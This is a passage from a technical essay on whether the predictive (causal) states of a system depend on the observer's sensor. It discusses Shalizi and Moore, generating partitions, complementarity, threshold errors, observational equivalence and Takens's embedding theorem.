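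The observer therefore chooses a tolerance as well as a sensor and an interval, and also chooses which loss to measure. The losses above are averages over all histories and equal the *relative entropy rate* between the exact and approximate models, a quantity that appears in *Information-related complexity* (2013). That paper also says that relating statistical complexity to the complexity of a task requires choosing a suitable task. An observer who cared about the worst case would get different states from one who cared about the average, as would one who cared more about rare symbols than common ones.

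The amount of data or the memory available could determine the tolerance, so that nobody has to choose it. But the states would then depend on how long the observer had been watching or how much it could store, both of which could differ between observers with identical sensors.

With approximation, the observer also loses uniqueness, which was the main attraction of causal states. Suppose two counts can share a group only if their chances of a 0 next differ by less than 0.1. The chance is 0.25 after a count of 1, about 0.333 after a count of 2 and 0.375 after a count of 3. The count of 2 can then go with either 1 or 3, but all three can't go together because the chances for 1 and 3 differ by 0.125. Requiring exactly equal forecasts avoids this ambiguity, because two forecasts that both equal a third must equal each other.

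The rule requires at least four groups, which can be formed in several ways, such as {0}, {1, 2}, {3}, {4 or more} or {0}, {1}, {2, 3}, {4 or more}. These two groupings are incomparable, so observers with the same sensor, sampling interval and tolerance can still end up with different states. Both groupings also lose a useful property of causal states, that the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. In the first grouping, an observer who remembers only "1 or 2" and then sees another 1 can't tell whether the next group is {1, 2} or {3}. Capping the count keeps this property, because the capped count and the next symbol always determine the new capped count. An observer who wants the property has to add it as another requirement.

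## The view that observers choose the question and the dynamics fix the answer

Once an observer has chosen a sensor, it cannot choose its causal states. Anyone who reads the flipping chain at every tick gets two causal states, and anyone who sees only the symbols of the machine with hidden states A and B gets infinitely many. Shalizi and Moore use this to argue that the choice of what to observe is subjective, but the system's behavior determines the causal states that follow from it. They circulated the argument in 2003, and *Foundations of Physics* published it about two decades later.

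Shalizi and Moore start from a dispute about *macrostates*, the coarse descriptions that thermodynamics uses in place of the exact positions and speeds of molecules. The physicist E. T. Jaynes held that entropy only measures how little somebody knows about the molecules. Shalizi and Moore object that an ice cube would then melt because its owner had become ignorant enough of it, which is absurd. But a purely objective reading also has trouble, because it implies that there is one correct level of description, yet physicists successfully describe the same fluid by a few totals, as in thermodynamics, or by densities that vary from place to place, as in hydrodynamics.

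Their solution accepts part of each side's position. An observer starts with the variables it can measure and cares about. If adding earlier readings to the current one improves its forecasts, the variables omit relevant information, and the observer has to measure more or keep a record of past readings. If two readings always lead to the same forecasts, it can stop distinguishing them. This process ends at the causal states. Hydrodynamics and thermodynamics can both be correct because observers use them to answer different questions.

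### Four ways that readings and states can be related

The current reading and the causal states each divide histories into groups. Shalizi and Moore list four ways the two divisions can be related.

The observer's readings and the predictive states can divide the microstates in the same way. For example, when an observer measures the pressure, volume and temperature of an ideal gas near equilibrium, earlier values add nothing to a forecast based on the present ones. The statistical complexity then also has a physical meaning, because it equals the number of bits that the readings provide about the microstate.

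The causal states can be finer than the readings, as with a ferromagnet. Its response to a magnetic field depends on the fields applied to it before (*hysteresis*), so the current field isn't enough for a forecast. An observer can fix this by either keeping a record of past fields or measuring the magnetization. Shalizi and Moore prove that when one partition of microstates refines another, adding some extra variable to the coarser partition always recovers the finer one, and usually many variables would work. In the system of two independent bits, for example, an observer who reads X and wants the full microstate can also read Y or whether the bits are equal. Either reading adds exactly 1 bit. The choice between such variables is practical, and some may be impossible to measure.

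Spin glasses, magnetic materials with disordered internal forces, look like a counterexample. Their response to an oscillating field varies with its frequency across sixteen orders of magnitude, so their past seems to matter on every time scale. Shalizi and Moore reply that a spin glass has many semi-stable arrangements, separated by energy barriers of different heights, and that a forecaster needs only the current probabilities of the arrangements within reach on the time scale of interest. This removes the need for a history but requires an enormous number of variables.

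The causal states can also be coarser than the readings. In a nematic liquid crystal, rod-shaped molecules line up along a direction called the director, and turning a rod end over end makes no difference. An observer who recorded the director as an arrow would find that its head pointed one way or the other by chance, so merging opposite arrows would lose no predictive power. A long interval between readings can have the same effect. If someone measures the pressure and energy of a litre of gas once a year, the molecules mix so thoroughly in between that earlier readings don't help predict later ones, and a single causal state remains.

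Finally, the two divisions can be incomparable. Shalizi and Moore give no example, but combining the previous cases gives one. Suppose an instrument records the field applied to a ferromagnet and the result of an unrelated coin toss. The causal states depend on past fields, which the current reading leaves out, but do not depend on the coin, which the reading includes.

These cases show that the position is more than a compromise between the two sides, because observers who are free to choose what they measure can still be wrong about which measurements matter. Someone who insists that the head of the director matters, or that last year's pressure reading does, has made a mistake that can be detected from data.

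### Argon and the definition of emergence

Shalizi and Moore also use causal states to say when a higher-level description is better than a lower-level one. Their example is a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature, pressure and number of atoms, whose only fluctuating macroscopic variable is its internal energy. They compare the *predictive efficiency* of forecasting this energy with that of forecasting the full microstate. Predictive efficiency, E/C, is the fraction of the stored information that bears on the future.

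| Description | Time step | Memory, C (bits) | Entropy rate, h (bits per step) | Predictive information, E (bits) | Efficiency, E/C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal energy | 1 millisecond | 33.3 | 4.4 | 28.9 | 0.87 |
| Microstate | 1 nanosecond | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 3.3 × 10²⁰ | 3.3 × 10²⁰ | 0.5 |

The time steps differ by a factor of a million, which favours the microstates. If both descriptions used a step of one nanosecond, the efficiency of the energy description would be almost 1, and if both used a step of one millisecond, the efficiency of the microstates would be almost 0.

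They say that one set of causal variables *emerges* from another if it is a coarse-graining of the other and has a higher predictive efficiency. Thermodynamics emerges from the mechanics of molecules in this sense. Some coarse-grainings have a lower efficiency than the original variables, and Crutchfield calls this *submergence*.

The two-bit system has descriptions of both kinds. The full microstate takes 2 bits of memory and gives 0.650 bits of predictive information, so its efficiency is 0.325. X alone has an efficiency of 0.531, so it emerges. Y has an efficiency of 0.119 and the equal-or-not reading has 0.075, so both submerge. The definition therefore distinguishes three descriptions that closure and memory could not.

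But efficiency depends on the instrument as well as the system. Energy varies continuously, so the number of bits in a reading depends on how finely the instrument rounds. Halving the rounding step adds about 1 bit to both C and h, which leaves E at 28.9 bits and lowers the efficiency from 0.87 to 0.84. The comparison for argon still holds, because the instrument would have to be more than 20 million times finer before the efficiency fell to 0.5.

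### Every predictive model of an interface reduces to the same one

Shalizi and Moore assume a passive observer. A more recent result, from Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), extends their case to agents that act, and to models built in quite different ways. *AI in a vat* considers how to simplify simulated worlds for testing AI agents without any agent being able to notice. It describes what the agent deals with as an *interface*, made up of the agent's possible actions and observations and the probabilities of observation sequences given action sequences.

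Many hidden mechanisms can produce the same interface. A model of the interface is *predictive* if its current state contains no information about future observations beyond what the agent's history already provides. Bisimulation provably reduces every predictive model of an interface to the same minimal model, the *epsilon-transducer*, apart from the labels on its states. Each state of the epsilon-transducer groups histories that give the same probabilities for future observations under every sequence of future actions.

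The main step of the proof is short. For any given sequence of future actions,

P(future | state) = P(future | state, history) = P(future | history).

The first equality holds because the state of such a model includes everything in the past that is relevant to what the model does next. The second holds because a predictive state contains no information that isn't in the history. So a model state gives the same forecasts as any history that could have led to it. Sorting the model's states by their forecasts therefore gives the same groups as sorting the histories by theirs, and these are the groups that bisimulation merges.

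For the A/B machine, one modeller might store every symbol while another tracks the probability that the machine is in B. Both models reduce to the count of ones since the last 0. The earlier uniqueness theorem compared ways of partitioning histories. This one also covers models whose states were not defined as groups of histories, so the result is harder to attribute to a choice of formalism.

It rests on several assumptions:

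- The interface is fixed in advance, so the theorem does not compare agents with different sensors or different actions.
- Observations never depend on actions that the agent has yet to take.
- The model reproduces the probabilities exactly. The theorem doesn't cover the approximate states that an agent with limited data would have to use.
- The model is predictive.

The last of these excludes many natural models. The two-state model of the A/B machine generates the right symbols, but it isn't predictive, because its state gives more information about the next symbol than the past symbols do. Bisimulation can't merge A and B, since only B emits a 0, so it leaves two states rather than producing the infinite set of counts.

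*AI in a vat* illustrates the difference with a robot that has a deck of thirteen cards. The robot sees only the colour of the top card, and can either move that card to the back or shuffle. A model of the deck's exact order has 13!, or about 6.2 billion, states. Merging orders with the same pattern of colours makes the model much smaller, but its state still includes colours that the robot hasn't seen, so it isn't predictive. The paper instead proposes counting the red and black cards seen since the last shuffle, which takes roughly 13² states. The count is enough to forecast the next unseen card. But cards moved to the back eventually return to the top, so predicting every future exactly also requires the order of the colours seen, which takes at most about 16,000 states.

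### A coarser sensor can have finer states

Shalizi and Moore overstate one of their claims about levels of description. Suppose a fine sensor's readings are already its causal states, and a coarse sensor merges some of those readings. Shalizi and Moore say the coarse sensor's causal states "cannot be any finer" than the fine sensor's. If that were true, higher levels would always be simplifications of lower ones.

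The A/B machine is a counterexample, because merging a few fine states can't produce the infinitely many states of an observer who sees only the symbols. In Shalizi and Moore's terms, the microstate can be the hidden state together with the last symbol, which gives three microstates: A after a 0, A after a 1, and B after a 1. The fine sensor reads the microstate, and the coarse sensor reads only the symbol.

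A defender could point out that the fine sensor doesn't quite meet the condition, because the two A microstates have the same future and so form one causal state. But if the chance of staying in A just after a 0 is 0.6 instead of 0.5, all three microstates have different futures, and the symbol-observer still gets a different forecast for every count.

The claim fails because the coarse observer's state records the history of symbols the observer has seen. The machine can be in B after one 1 or after fifty, and only the observer's record contains the count. Two copies of the machine can therefore be in the same microstate while their observers are in different causal states. This problem didn't arise with the ferromagnet, because its magnetization preserves what matters about past fields.

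The gap in Shalizi and Moore's reasoning is the step that turns causal states into regions of microstates. They match each history to the microstates that the system could be in after producing it, and treat the resulting regions as a partition. The A/B machine could be in A or B after a 0 and a single 1, and also after a 0 and two 1s. The two histories therefore give the same region, but they belong to different causal states because the probability of B is 1/2 after the first and 2/3 after the second. Shalizi and Moore explicitly allow random microdynamics, so their argument was supposed to cover this example.

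Their construction does work if the present microstate determines the past. Each microstate then has only one possible history of readings, and so belongs to only one causal state. In classical mechanics, the motion of molecules in an isolated gas meets this condition.

An example from Crutchfield and Shalizi shows that removing the randomness isn't enough on its own. The *logistic map* deterministically takes a number x between 0 and 1 to 4x(1 − x). Their sensor outputs "b" if x is at least about 0.854 and "a" otherwise. Its readings have the same statistics as the symbols of the A/B machine, with "b" in place of 0 and "a" in place of 1, so they also have infinitely many causal states. Each x determines the next value but not the previous one. If x is now 0.206, the previous value could have been 0.0545, which gives "a", or 0.9455, which gives "b". Even someone who knew x exactly therefore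 could not work out how long ago the last "b" occurred.

Even if the dynamics are reversible, the claim fails for some pairs of sensors. When the fine sensor reads only part of the microstate, its readings can form a random chain like the three microstates above. The coarse observer's states would then be regions of microstates, but they might not be groups of the fine sensor's readings.

*Software in the natural world*, by Rosas and colleagues, supports part of the claim. The states that a fine observer needs to predict the *coarse* readings are always a coarsening of that observer's full causal states. In the A/B machine, the states needed are A and B. They can differ from the states that the coarse observer needs, because the coarse observer has only its own record. If the coarse record is informationally closed, meaning that knowing the microstate would not improve forecasts of it, the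 two sets match and the coarse causal states are a coarsening of the fine ones. Closure is sufficient for this coarsening relation but not necessary. The record in the delayed coin copy is not closed, but its single causal state is trivially a coarsening of any set of states.

### How much is left to the observer

The central position holds despite the counterexample, because the machine and the sensor still determine the infinite set of counts. But it now supports a weaker kind of objectivity. Two people with the same sensor and the same record must be in the same causal state, and if they disagree about the forecast, at least one is wrong. But the state may not be a feature of the system that a third person could find by examining it.

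The answer also depends on more than the dynamics, because causal states are defined by probabilities, and in a deterministic system every probability comes from a distribution over starting microstates. If that distribution only expresses somebody's ignorance, the answer is partly subjective too. Shalizi and Moore admit that they haven't explained why it is legitimate to treat a mechanical system statistically. They reject choosing the maximum-entropy distribution and appeal instead to the way large systems mix and to a philosophical assumption that the world's initial conditions are "generic". This seems reasonable for a gas, where many different starting distributions soon lead to the same statistics. It helps less with a system whose statistics always depend on its starting state, such as the three-step cycle read at every third step.

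Shalizi and Moore conclude that "Nature has no preferred questions." Dependence on an observer does not make the answer a matter of opinion. The distance to Paris, for example, depends on where one measures from, but it is fixed once the starting point is chosen. Robertson and Prunkl (2023), in *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?*, similarly conclude that thermodynamics as a whole is relative to an agent's resources but not subjective. In a presentation, Gyenis and Hofer-Szabó list being "objective but observer-relative" among the features of macrostates.

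This is a good answer to the charge that predictive states are arbitrary. It is less help to someone who wants to know which states a system *has*, because the observer makes two choices. Shalizi and Moore say that the initial variables reflect both what we can observe and what we want to predict, and these can differ. Suppose an observer reads both the fair coin and its delayed copy. The observer needs only one state to predict just the coin's future values, but two to predict just the copy's. The sensor is the same in both cases, so the states also depend on which readings the observer wants to predict.

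This means that "the agent prefers state A to state B" can be a definite claim once someone has specified the interface and what the agent's states are supposed to predict. But two agents with different interfaces have two lists of states, and Shalizi and Moore's position gives no way to translate between the lists or choose which to use.

Predictive efficiency is higher for X than for Y in the two-bit system, and Shalizi and Moore suggest that it gives a hint about what makes a good set of variables. But regularity of any kind raises efficiency. A part of the system that strictly alternated between 0 and 1 would have an efficiency of 1, even if nobody had any use for it. Using efficiency to choose between questions therefore depends on a prior choice about what descriptions are for.

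One of the unsolved puzzles that Shalizi and Moore list is a better reason to doubt that all questions are equal. Temperature is a good variable for almost everything, including systems with radically different microscopic physics, and they say that nobody, to their knowledge, can explain why. If the dynamics made all questions equally good, we might expect each kind of system to need its own variables. The way physicists select variables could explain some of this. Shalizi and Moore also ask why so many good variables are additive across the parts of a system, and suggest that other additive quantities may exist that physicists ignore because they behave badly over time. But physicists can only select well-behaved variables if the dynamics make some variables better behaved than others.

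## The view that different measurements give incompatible descriptions

Shalizi and Moore let an observer start from any variables. In *Complementarity in classical dynamical systems* (2006), beim Graben and Atmanspacher also begin with the observer's choice and let the dynamics determine the rest, but they think some choices are much better than others. They argue that most sensors leave part of the system permanently inaccessible, and that two observers with such sensors should expect their descriptions to be incompatible. They call the extreme cases *complementary*, a word physicists use for pairs of quantum properties, such as position and momentum, that cannot both have exact values.

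### From one reading to an endless record

From a single reading, an observer learns only which cell of the measurement partition contains the microstate. A second reading adds information if the microstate has moved in the meantime. If the first reading is A and the second is B, the starting microstate must lie in the part of A from which the dynamics lead to B. Each further reading can shrink this region, and so can earlier readings if the dynamics can run backwards. Beim Graben and Atmanspacher consider an infinite record of past and future readings and ask how small the region becomes.

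For some combinations of system and sensor, the set of microstates consistent with the complete record shrinks to a point. The *baker's map* stretches a square with sides of length 1 to twice its width and half its height, cuts it down the middle, and puts the right half on top of the left. If we write the horizontal coordinate x and the vertical coordinate y in binary, the map moves the first digit of x to the front of y. A sensor that reports "left" or "right" reads the first digit of x. Its future readings give the remaining digits of x one at a time, and its past readings give the digits of y. The complete record therefore identifies the microstate, so the left-right partition is *generating*.

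The same sensor does badly if nothing in the square moves. Every reading then repeats the first, and even an endless record tells the observer only which half contains the microstate. All this observer can ever establish is whether the microstate lies in certain regions, namely the cells that remain after endless measurement and any combination of those cells. Beim Graben and Atmanspacher compare two sensors by comparing their lists of such regions, ignoring differences of probability zero:

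- Two partitions are *compatible* if the lists are the same.
- They are *incompatible* if the lists differ.
- They are *complementary* if the lists share only the whole space and the empty set.

Any two generating partitions are compatible by this definition, because both observers can establish everything.

The motionless square is also their example of complementarity. One sensor reports left or right, and another reports bottom or top. The first observer's list contains the left half, the right half, the whole square and the empty set. The second observer's list has the bottom and top halves instead of the left and right, so the lists share only the trivial entries. The analogy with quantum physics is that certainty about one reading leaves the other uncertain. If the microstate is equally likely to be anywhere in the left half, the left-right reading is certain but the bottom-top reading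 is 50-50. No distribution that both observers can establish makes both readings certain.

Whether two sensors are compatible can depend on the time between readings. In *Epistemic Entanglement due to Non-Generating Partitions of Classical Dynamical Systems* (2013), beim Graben, Filk and Atmanspacher consider an oscillator, such as a weight on a spring. One sensor records the sign of its position and the other the sign of its momentum. If observers take readings every half period, both signs reverse each time, and neither record contains any information about the other sign, so the sensors are incompatible. If they take readings every quarter period, the sign of the position at each reading equals the sign of the momentum at the previous one. Each observer can then work out both signs, so the sensors are compatible.

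### Incompatible descriptions need not conflict

Two descriptions can both be true and still count as incompatible under this definition. Suppose a third sensor in the motionless square reports the quadrant. The left-right partition is a coarsening of the quadrant partition, but the two count as incompatible because the quadrant observer's list contains single quadrants and the left-right observer's doesn't.

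The definition in Atmanspacher and beim Graben's *Complementary Observables and Non-Boolean Logic Outside Quantum Physics* (2015) handles two cases less well than the 2006 definition. Under this later definition, two partitions are compatible only if both are generating, and complementary if the cells that remain after endless measurement have none in common. This has the strange result that the quadrant sensor is complementary to its own coarsening, because no quadrant is also a half. The oscillator is also a counterexample to their claim that two partitions always end up with different cells if at least one of them is not generating. When the observers take readings every quarter period, neither sensor is generating, but both end up with the same four cells.

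Even by the 2006 definition, complementary sensors may be measuring unrelated things. The two independent bits X and Y are an example. If we count the results of all the random flips as part of the microstate, any region on both observers' lists corresponds to an event that is independent of itself, which means its probability is 0 or 1. The lists therefore share only trivial regions, and the two sensors are complementary. The same is true of a thermometer in Oslo and a roulette wheel in Macau, if they are independent. In both examples, nothing one observer knows is evidence against what the other knows.

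In the motionless square, the complementarity disappears for an observer who receives both readings. That observer learns the quadrant, which makes both the left-right and the bottom-top reading certain. The observer still can't determine the exact microstate, but the two sensors no longer seem to conflict. The analogy with quantum measurement is weakest here, because the definition compares what each observer can establish alone and doesn't require that using one sensor prevent using the other.

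Atmanspacher and beim Graben also discuss a thought experiment that does have this requirement, the mathematician David Foulis's firefly box. The box has two translucent windows. The front window shows whether the firefly's glow is on the left or the right, the side window shows whether it is at the front or the back, and neither shows anything if the firefly isn't glowing. If an observer can look through only one window at a time, the statements available from the two windows combine into a logic in which the ordinary rules for "and" and "or" can fail. But this restriction comes from the rule that only one window can be used at a time, and a second observer at the other window would remove it. Sometimes a second observer can't help, for instance when two chemical tests each use up the only sample. Anyone who claims this has to show it for the particular sensors, and a non-generating partition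 isn't evidence of it.

Atmanspacher and beim Graben suggest that mental states are groupings of brain states, and that if the grouping is not generating, psychologists could find quantum-like effects in an entirely classical brain. That is possible, but a grouping that leaves out information does not by itself explain why two psychological measurements would exclude each other.

### A threshold in the wrong place

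Experimenters often turn continuous measurements into symbols with a threshold, for example by recording only whether a temperature is above or below some value. Bollt, Stanford and colleagues (2000), in *Validity of threshold-crossing analysis of symbolic dynamics from chaotic time series*, studied the effects of misplacing the threshold. Their main example is the *tent map*, which takes a number x between 0 and 1 to 1 − 2|x − 1/2|, so 0.3 goes to 0.6 and 0.8 goes to 0.4. A threshold at 1/2 is generating. They wrote "a" for values below the threshold and "b" for values above it.

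They measured the *topological entropy* of the record, which is the rate at which the number of possible words (strings of symbols) grows with word length. If every string of a's and b's can occur, the topological entropy is ln 2, or about 0.693. Unlike the entropy rate, it ignores how often each word occurs.

For each of 1,024 evenly spaced thresholds between 0 and 1, Bollt and colleagues estimated the entropy by counting the distinct words of 4 to 18 symbols in a trajectory of 2²⁰ (about a million) points. The entropy was about ln 2 at the correct threshold and zero at the two extremes, where only one symbol ever occurs. In between, it changed in irregular steps, rising as well as falling as the threshold moved from the centre to either extreme. A second method gave essentially the same graph. It represents the possible records as paths through a network and calculates the entropy from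 the largest eigenvalue of the network's transition matrix.

One might expect the entropy only to fall as the threshold moves away from 1/2. Two values at equal distances on either side of 1/2 have the same next value and therefore the same future. A threshold at 1/2 gives them different first symbols, but any other threshold leaves some of these pairs on the same side, and an observer who starts watching at that moment can't tell them apart. The further the threshold moves, the more pairs it fails to separate. But a word that disappears on the way can come back later. Bollt and colleagues' example is the word abbba, and two starting values are enough to follow what happens to it:

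| Starting value | Next four values | Threshold 0.375 | Threshold 0.3125 | Threshold 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.72, 0.56, 0.88, 0.24 | abbba | bbbba | bbbba |
| 0.13 | 0.26, 0.52, 0.96, 0.08 | aabba | aabba | abbba |

The first trajectory stops producing the word when the threshold drops below 0.36, and the second starts producing it when the threshold drops below 0.26. With the threshold at 0.3125, no trajectory produces it. If a sequence begins with "ab" at this threshold, its second value is between 0.3125 and 0.625, so its third is at least 0.625 and its fourth is at most 0.75. If the fourth is also above the threshold, the fifth is at least 0.5, so the fifth symbol is b.

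A threshold closer to the correct one can therefore give a worse estimate of the entropy than one further away. Bollt and colleagues found similar graphs for the Hénon map, a chaotic system with two variables, and for measurements of a chaotic chemical reaction, the Belousov-Zhabotinsky reaction. For the Hénon map, the conjectured generating boundary is a complicated zigzag, so a straight threshold is unlikely to match it. The chemical data are weaker evidence about the effect of misplacing the threshold, because nobody knows where the correct boundary is, but they show that the irregular dependence on the threshold also occurs in experimental data.

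Bollt and colleagues conclude that threshold methods severely misrepresent the underlying dynamics. This is fair if the aim is to learn about the underlying system, but a misplaced threshold is not a mistake for an observer who only wants to predict its own symbols. A change of variable turns the logistic map discussed earlier into the tent map, and the misplaced threshold of about 0.854 into 3/4. The readings then have the statistics of the A/B machine, and so infinitely many causal states. Two b's never occur in a row, which lowers the topological entropy to about 0.481. At the correct threshold, if all starting values are equally likely, the readings are fair coin tosses, with a single causal state. Past readings therefore help predict later ones at the misplaced threshold but not at the correct one, even though the correct one is best for working out where the system started.

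### How rare generating partitions are

Observers could avoid incompatibility by using generating partitions, but Beim Graben and Atmanspacher write that these are "known only for very few invertible systems", and name the torus map, the standard map and the Hénon map. They therefore expect descriptions based on arbitrarily chosen partitions to be incompatible.

Werndl (2009), in *Are Deterministic Descriptions And Indeterministic Descriptions Observationally Equivalent?*, points out that a system has such a partition if it is *ergodic* (almost every trajectory spends the expected share of its time in each region) and if no sensor's readings can have an entropy rate above some finite limit. Werndl thinks basically all deterministic systems in science satisfy the second condition. Li and Lan (2026), in *The Symbolic Partition of Chaotic Flows Based on Ordinal Patterns*, write that existence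 proofs cover only *hyperbolic* systems, whose dynamics stretch and squeeze in an especially regular way, but they want an exact match between symbol sequences and trajectories. Werndl's theorem allows exceptions of probability zero and places no limit on how convoluted the cells can be, so a partition that exists in Werndl's sense might not correspond to any sensor that somebody could build.

Researchers have made progress on finding good boundaries. Chaotic maps fold the space of microstates onto itself, so a good boundary has to separate points that the fold brings together. In *The symbolic partition with generalized Koopman analysis* (2025), Li, Guo and Lan use this fact to find boundaries. They estimate from data how the map moves distributions, then look for a pattern that is positive in one region, negative in the next, and cancels out after one step. The cancellation means the map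 has laid one region on top of the other, so the boundary must run between them. For the Hénon map, their boundary is nearly identical to the one Grassberger and Kantz conjectured in 1985, and a small amount of added noise changed it little. They also partitioned a driven oscillator and a three-variable map. Li and Lan have since extended the method to four well-known chaotic systems in continuous time, including Lorenz's model of convection, by recording the state whenever a trajectory crosses a suitable surface.

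"Very few" is therefore out of date for systems with good candidate generating partitions, though it still holds for systems with proven ones. Even the Hénon boundary used as the benchmark is a conjecture. The systems in these tests have only a few variables, and Li and colleagues accept that noisy data have no generating partition, so their method looks for the partition of the underlying noise-free system. Most real sensors probably do leave microstates inaccessible, as beim Graben and Atmanspacher argue. But this implies only that different sensors usually leave out different information, not that their readings conflict.

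Two generating sensors don't necessarily have the same predictive states either. In the baker's map, a bottom-top sensor reads the first digit of y, which was the first digit of x one step earlier. If every microstate is equally likely, the left-right and bottom-top records are the fair coin and its delayed copy from before. Both sensors are generating, and so is a sensor that reads the quadrant, so all three are compatible. But the first two have one causal state each, and the third has two. The complete record that identifies the microstate includes all future readings, while a causal state depends only on past readings. Compatibility in this sense therefore doesn't determine what observers can predict from the past.

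### Deterministic or random, depending on the sensor

The baker's map is deterministic, since the exact microstate determines every later one, but its left-right readings have the same statistics as tosses of a fair coin. Werndl calls a deterministic system and a random process *observationally equivalent* when the system's readings have the same possible values as the process and the same probabilities for every sequence. The example is less artificial than it looks, because the map also describes a particle that bounces between mirrors and keeps returning to a square, and an observer might well record only which half of the square it returns to.

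A natural guess is that the randomness comes from using such a crude sensor and would fade with a better one. For the baker's map it doesn't:

| Sensor | Cells | Causal states | Memory (bits) | Uncertainty about the next reading (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 × 2 grid | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 16 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| 32 × 32 grid | 1,024 | 512 | 9 | 1 |
| 1,024 × 1,024 grid | 1,048,576 | 524,288 | 19 | 1 |

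A finer grid locates the particle more precisely and lets the observer predict more of each reading. But each step also reveals a binary digit of x that was previously too small for the grid to register. That digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so one bit of uncertainty remains at every resolution.

Werndl proves a general version of this, using a standard of closeness from Ornstein and Weiss's *Statistical properties of chaotic systems* (1991). For any margin of error, however small, there is a Markov process whose outcomes stay within that margin of the deterministic system's microstate, except with a probability smaller than the margin. The theorem covers systems whose trajectories match, one to one, the outcomes of repeated independent tosses of a coin or die. Werndl's examples include some models of colliding hard spheres, the logistic map and the Hénon map. The Markov process can't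 in general be a sequence of independent tosses, because at a fine enough scale each microstate visibly constrains the next. Werndl's *On the Observational Equivalence of Continuous-Time Deterministic and Indeterministic Descriptions* (2011) proves similar results for continuous time.

Going from a random description to a deterministic one is easier, since every random process has a deterministic counterpart whose microstate is the entire sequence of past and future outcomes. Werndl calls this "a cheat". The same objection could be made to Armstrong's deterministic counterparts of POMDPs, which store the results of random events in the starting state. The hard-sphere and Hénon examples are more interesting because scientists already used those systems for other reasons.

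Werndl shows that, for a wide class of deterministic systems, any sensor with finitely many possible readings (and more than one) has some reading that can be followed by at least two different readings. This applies even to a wheel that turns by the same irrational fraction of a full turn at every step, which is not chaotic. The result shows less than it seems to, because it considers only the current reading. An observer who remembers earlier readings can locate the wheel more and more precisely, and the uncertainty about the next reading shrinks towards zero. In the baker's map, by contrast, one bit of uncertainty remains no matter how much the observer remembers. A test for randomness should therefore use the whole past, as the definition of causal states does.

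Philosophers disagree about what to conclude from these equivalences. Patrick Suppes argued in 1993 that for many phenomena, no observations could decide between a deterministic and a random description. John Winnie replied that the deterministic description is preferable, provided that more accurate measurement is always possible in principle. The baker's map gives every row of the table above, but the random process for one grid does not describe finer grids, so somebody with a better sensor would need a new process.

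Werndl rejects both positions, arguing that the better description is the one that matches what the phenomenon is really like. If we don't know that, the choice depends on other evidence, such as fundamental physics. In *Can the world be shown to be indeterministic after all?* (2010), Wüthrich sides largely with Winnie. He replies to Werndl's suggestion that accuracy might be limited in principle by saying that classical physics gives no reason to believe in such a limit. He also objects that Suppes considered mainly classical systems, although the ultimate theory of the world will presumably be a quantum theory. *Physics without Determinism* (2019) is closer to Suppes. It argues that any theory can be made deterministic by adding the results of every possible experiment to it, and that the choice is ultimately a matter of metaphysics.

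Winnie's asymmetry is real, but it depends on sensors that the left-right observer of the baker's map doesn't have. That observer has one causal state and gives even odds on the next reading. Both would be the same if the readings came from a genuinely random coin. An observer with a finer grid can tell the two cases apart, because the grid shows several of the coming left-right readings.

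## The view that adequate sensors recover the same state

One explanation for this disagreement is that some sensors are inadequate. On this view, observers whose sensors miss nothing important will all arrive at the same state. Mathematicians have proved versions of this claim for exact partitions and for sensors with smoothly varying readings, and two AI safety researchers have proved one for the hidden variables in an agent's model. The results don't all concern the same kind of state, and each depends on conditions that ordinary sensors can fail to meet.

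### Generating partitions agree about where the system started

The *doubling map* takes a number x between 0 and 1, doubles it, and drops the whole-number part, so 0.3 goes to 0.6 and 0.6 goes to 0.2. As in the baker's map, a sensor that reports which half contains x gives the binary digits of the starting value one at a time, so the partition into halves is generating. Starting from 0.3, the readings are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, and so on.

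A sensor that reports which third contains x is also generating, although thirds and halves are incomparable partitions. Two different starting values in the same third are less than 1/3 apart, and each tick doubles that distance as long as they stay in the same third. Once the distance reaches 1/6, the next tick leaves them at least 1/3 apart, and the sensor gives them different readings.

| Sensor | Readings from 0.3 | Readings from 0.7 |
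|---|---|---|
| Which half? | 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Which third? | low, middle, low, middle, high | high, middle, high, middle, low |
| In the middle half? | yes, yes, no, yes, no | yes, yes, no, yes, no |

Two observers with different generating partitions could each work out the other's complete record from their own, apart from exceptions of probability zero. This is because each complete record determines the starting microstate, which determines the other record. For example, the observer of halves needs four readings to work out that 0.3 is in the lowest third, because 0.3 first differs from 1/3, which is 0.010101... in binary, at the fourth binary digit.

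The sensor in the last row is not generating. If two values are mirror images, like 0.3 and 0.7, their successors are mirror images too. The middle half is its own mirror image, so the two values produce identical records no matter how much data is collected.

Even the two generating sensors recover the same state only in hindsight. After twenty readings, the observer of halves knows the starting value to within a millionth, but knows only which half contains the current value. As with the baker's map, generating sensors can have different causal states. If all starting values are equally likely, the record of halves is again a series of fair coin tosses, so its observer has only one causal state. In the record of thirds, "low" leads to "low" or "middle", "middle" leads to "high" or "low", and "high" leads to "middle" or "high", always with even odds, so its observer has three causal states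 and needs 1.585 bits of memory.

The observers do agree about how unpredictable the system is, since each is uncertain by exactly 1 bit about the next reading. Kolmogorov and Sinai showed in the late 1950s that all generating partitions of a system have the same entropy rate. So this argument shows that the observers share a starting microstate and an entropy rate, but not that they need to remember the same things.

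Errors in the readings weaken even that. The observer of halves sees each binary digit only once, so a misread digit cannot be recovered. The observer of thirds can catch some mistakes, because "low" is never followed by "high" in correct readings.

### Rebuilding a state from delayed readings

In 1981 the mathematician Floris Takens proved that a sensor's consecutive readings can determine a system's present state. His theorem applies to a deterministic, reversible system whose microstates form a smooth, bounded space with d dimensions, and to a sensor that returns a single number that varies smoothly with the microstate. For a *generic* combination of system and sensor, 2d + 1 consecutive readings determine the microstate, so seven readings are enough for a three-dimensional state. The correspondence between lists of readings and microstates is smooth in both directions, so nearby lists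 correspond to nearby microstates.

The count 2d + 1 comes from the number of dimensions needed to avoid crossings, where two different microstates give the same list of readings. A closed loop drawn on paper can cross itself, and nudging the line moves the crossing without removing it. In three dimensions, a slight nudge can separate the two strands. A loop has d = 1, so 2d + 1 is 3.

Suppose a wheel turns by the same angle at every tick, and a sensor reads the height of a mark on its rim. One reading leaves two possible positions, one on the way up and one on the way down. A second reading settles which it is, unless the wheel makes a whole number of half turns per tick. Another observer could read the mark's sideways position instead. The readings would differ, but both observers could work out the angle, and each could convert their list of readings into the other's.

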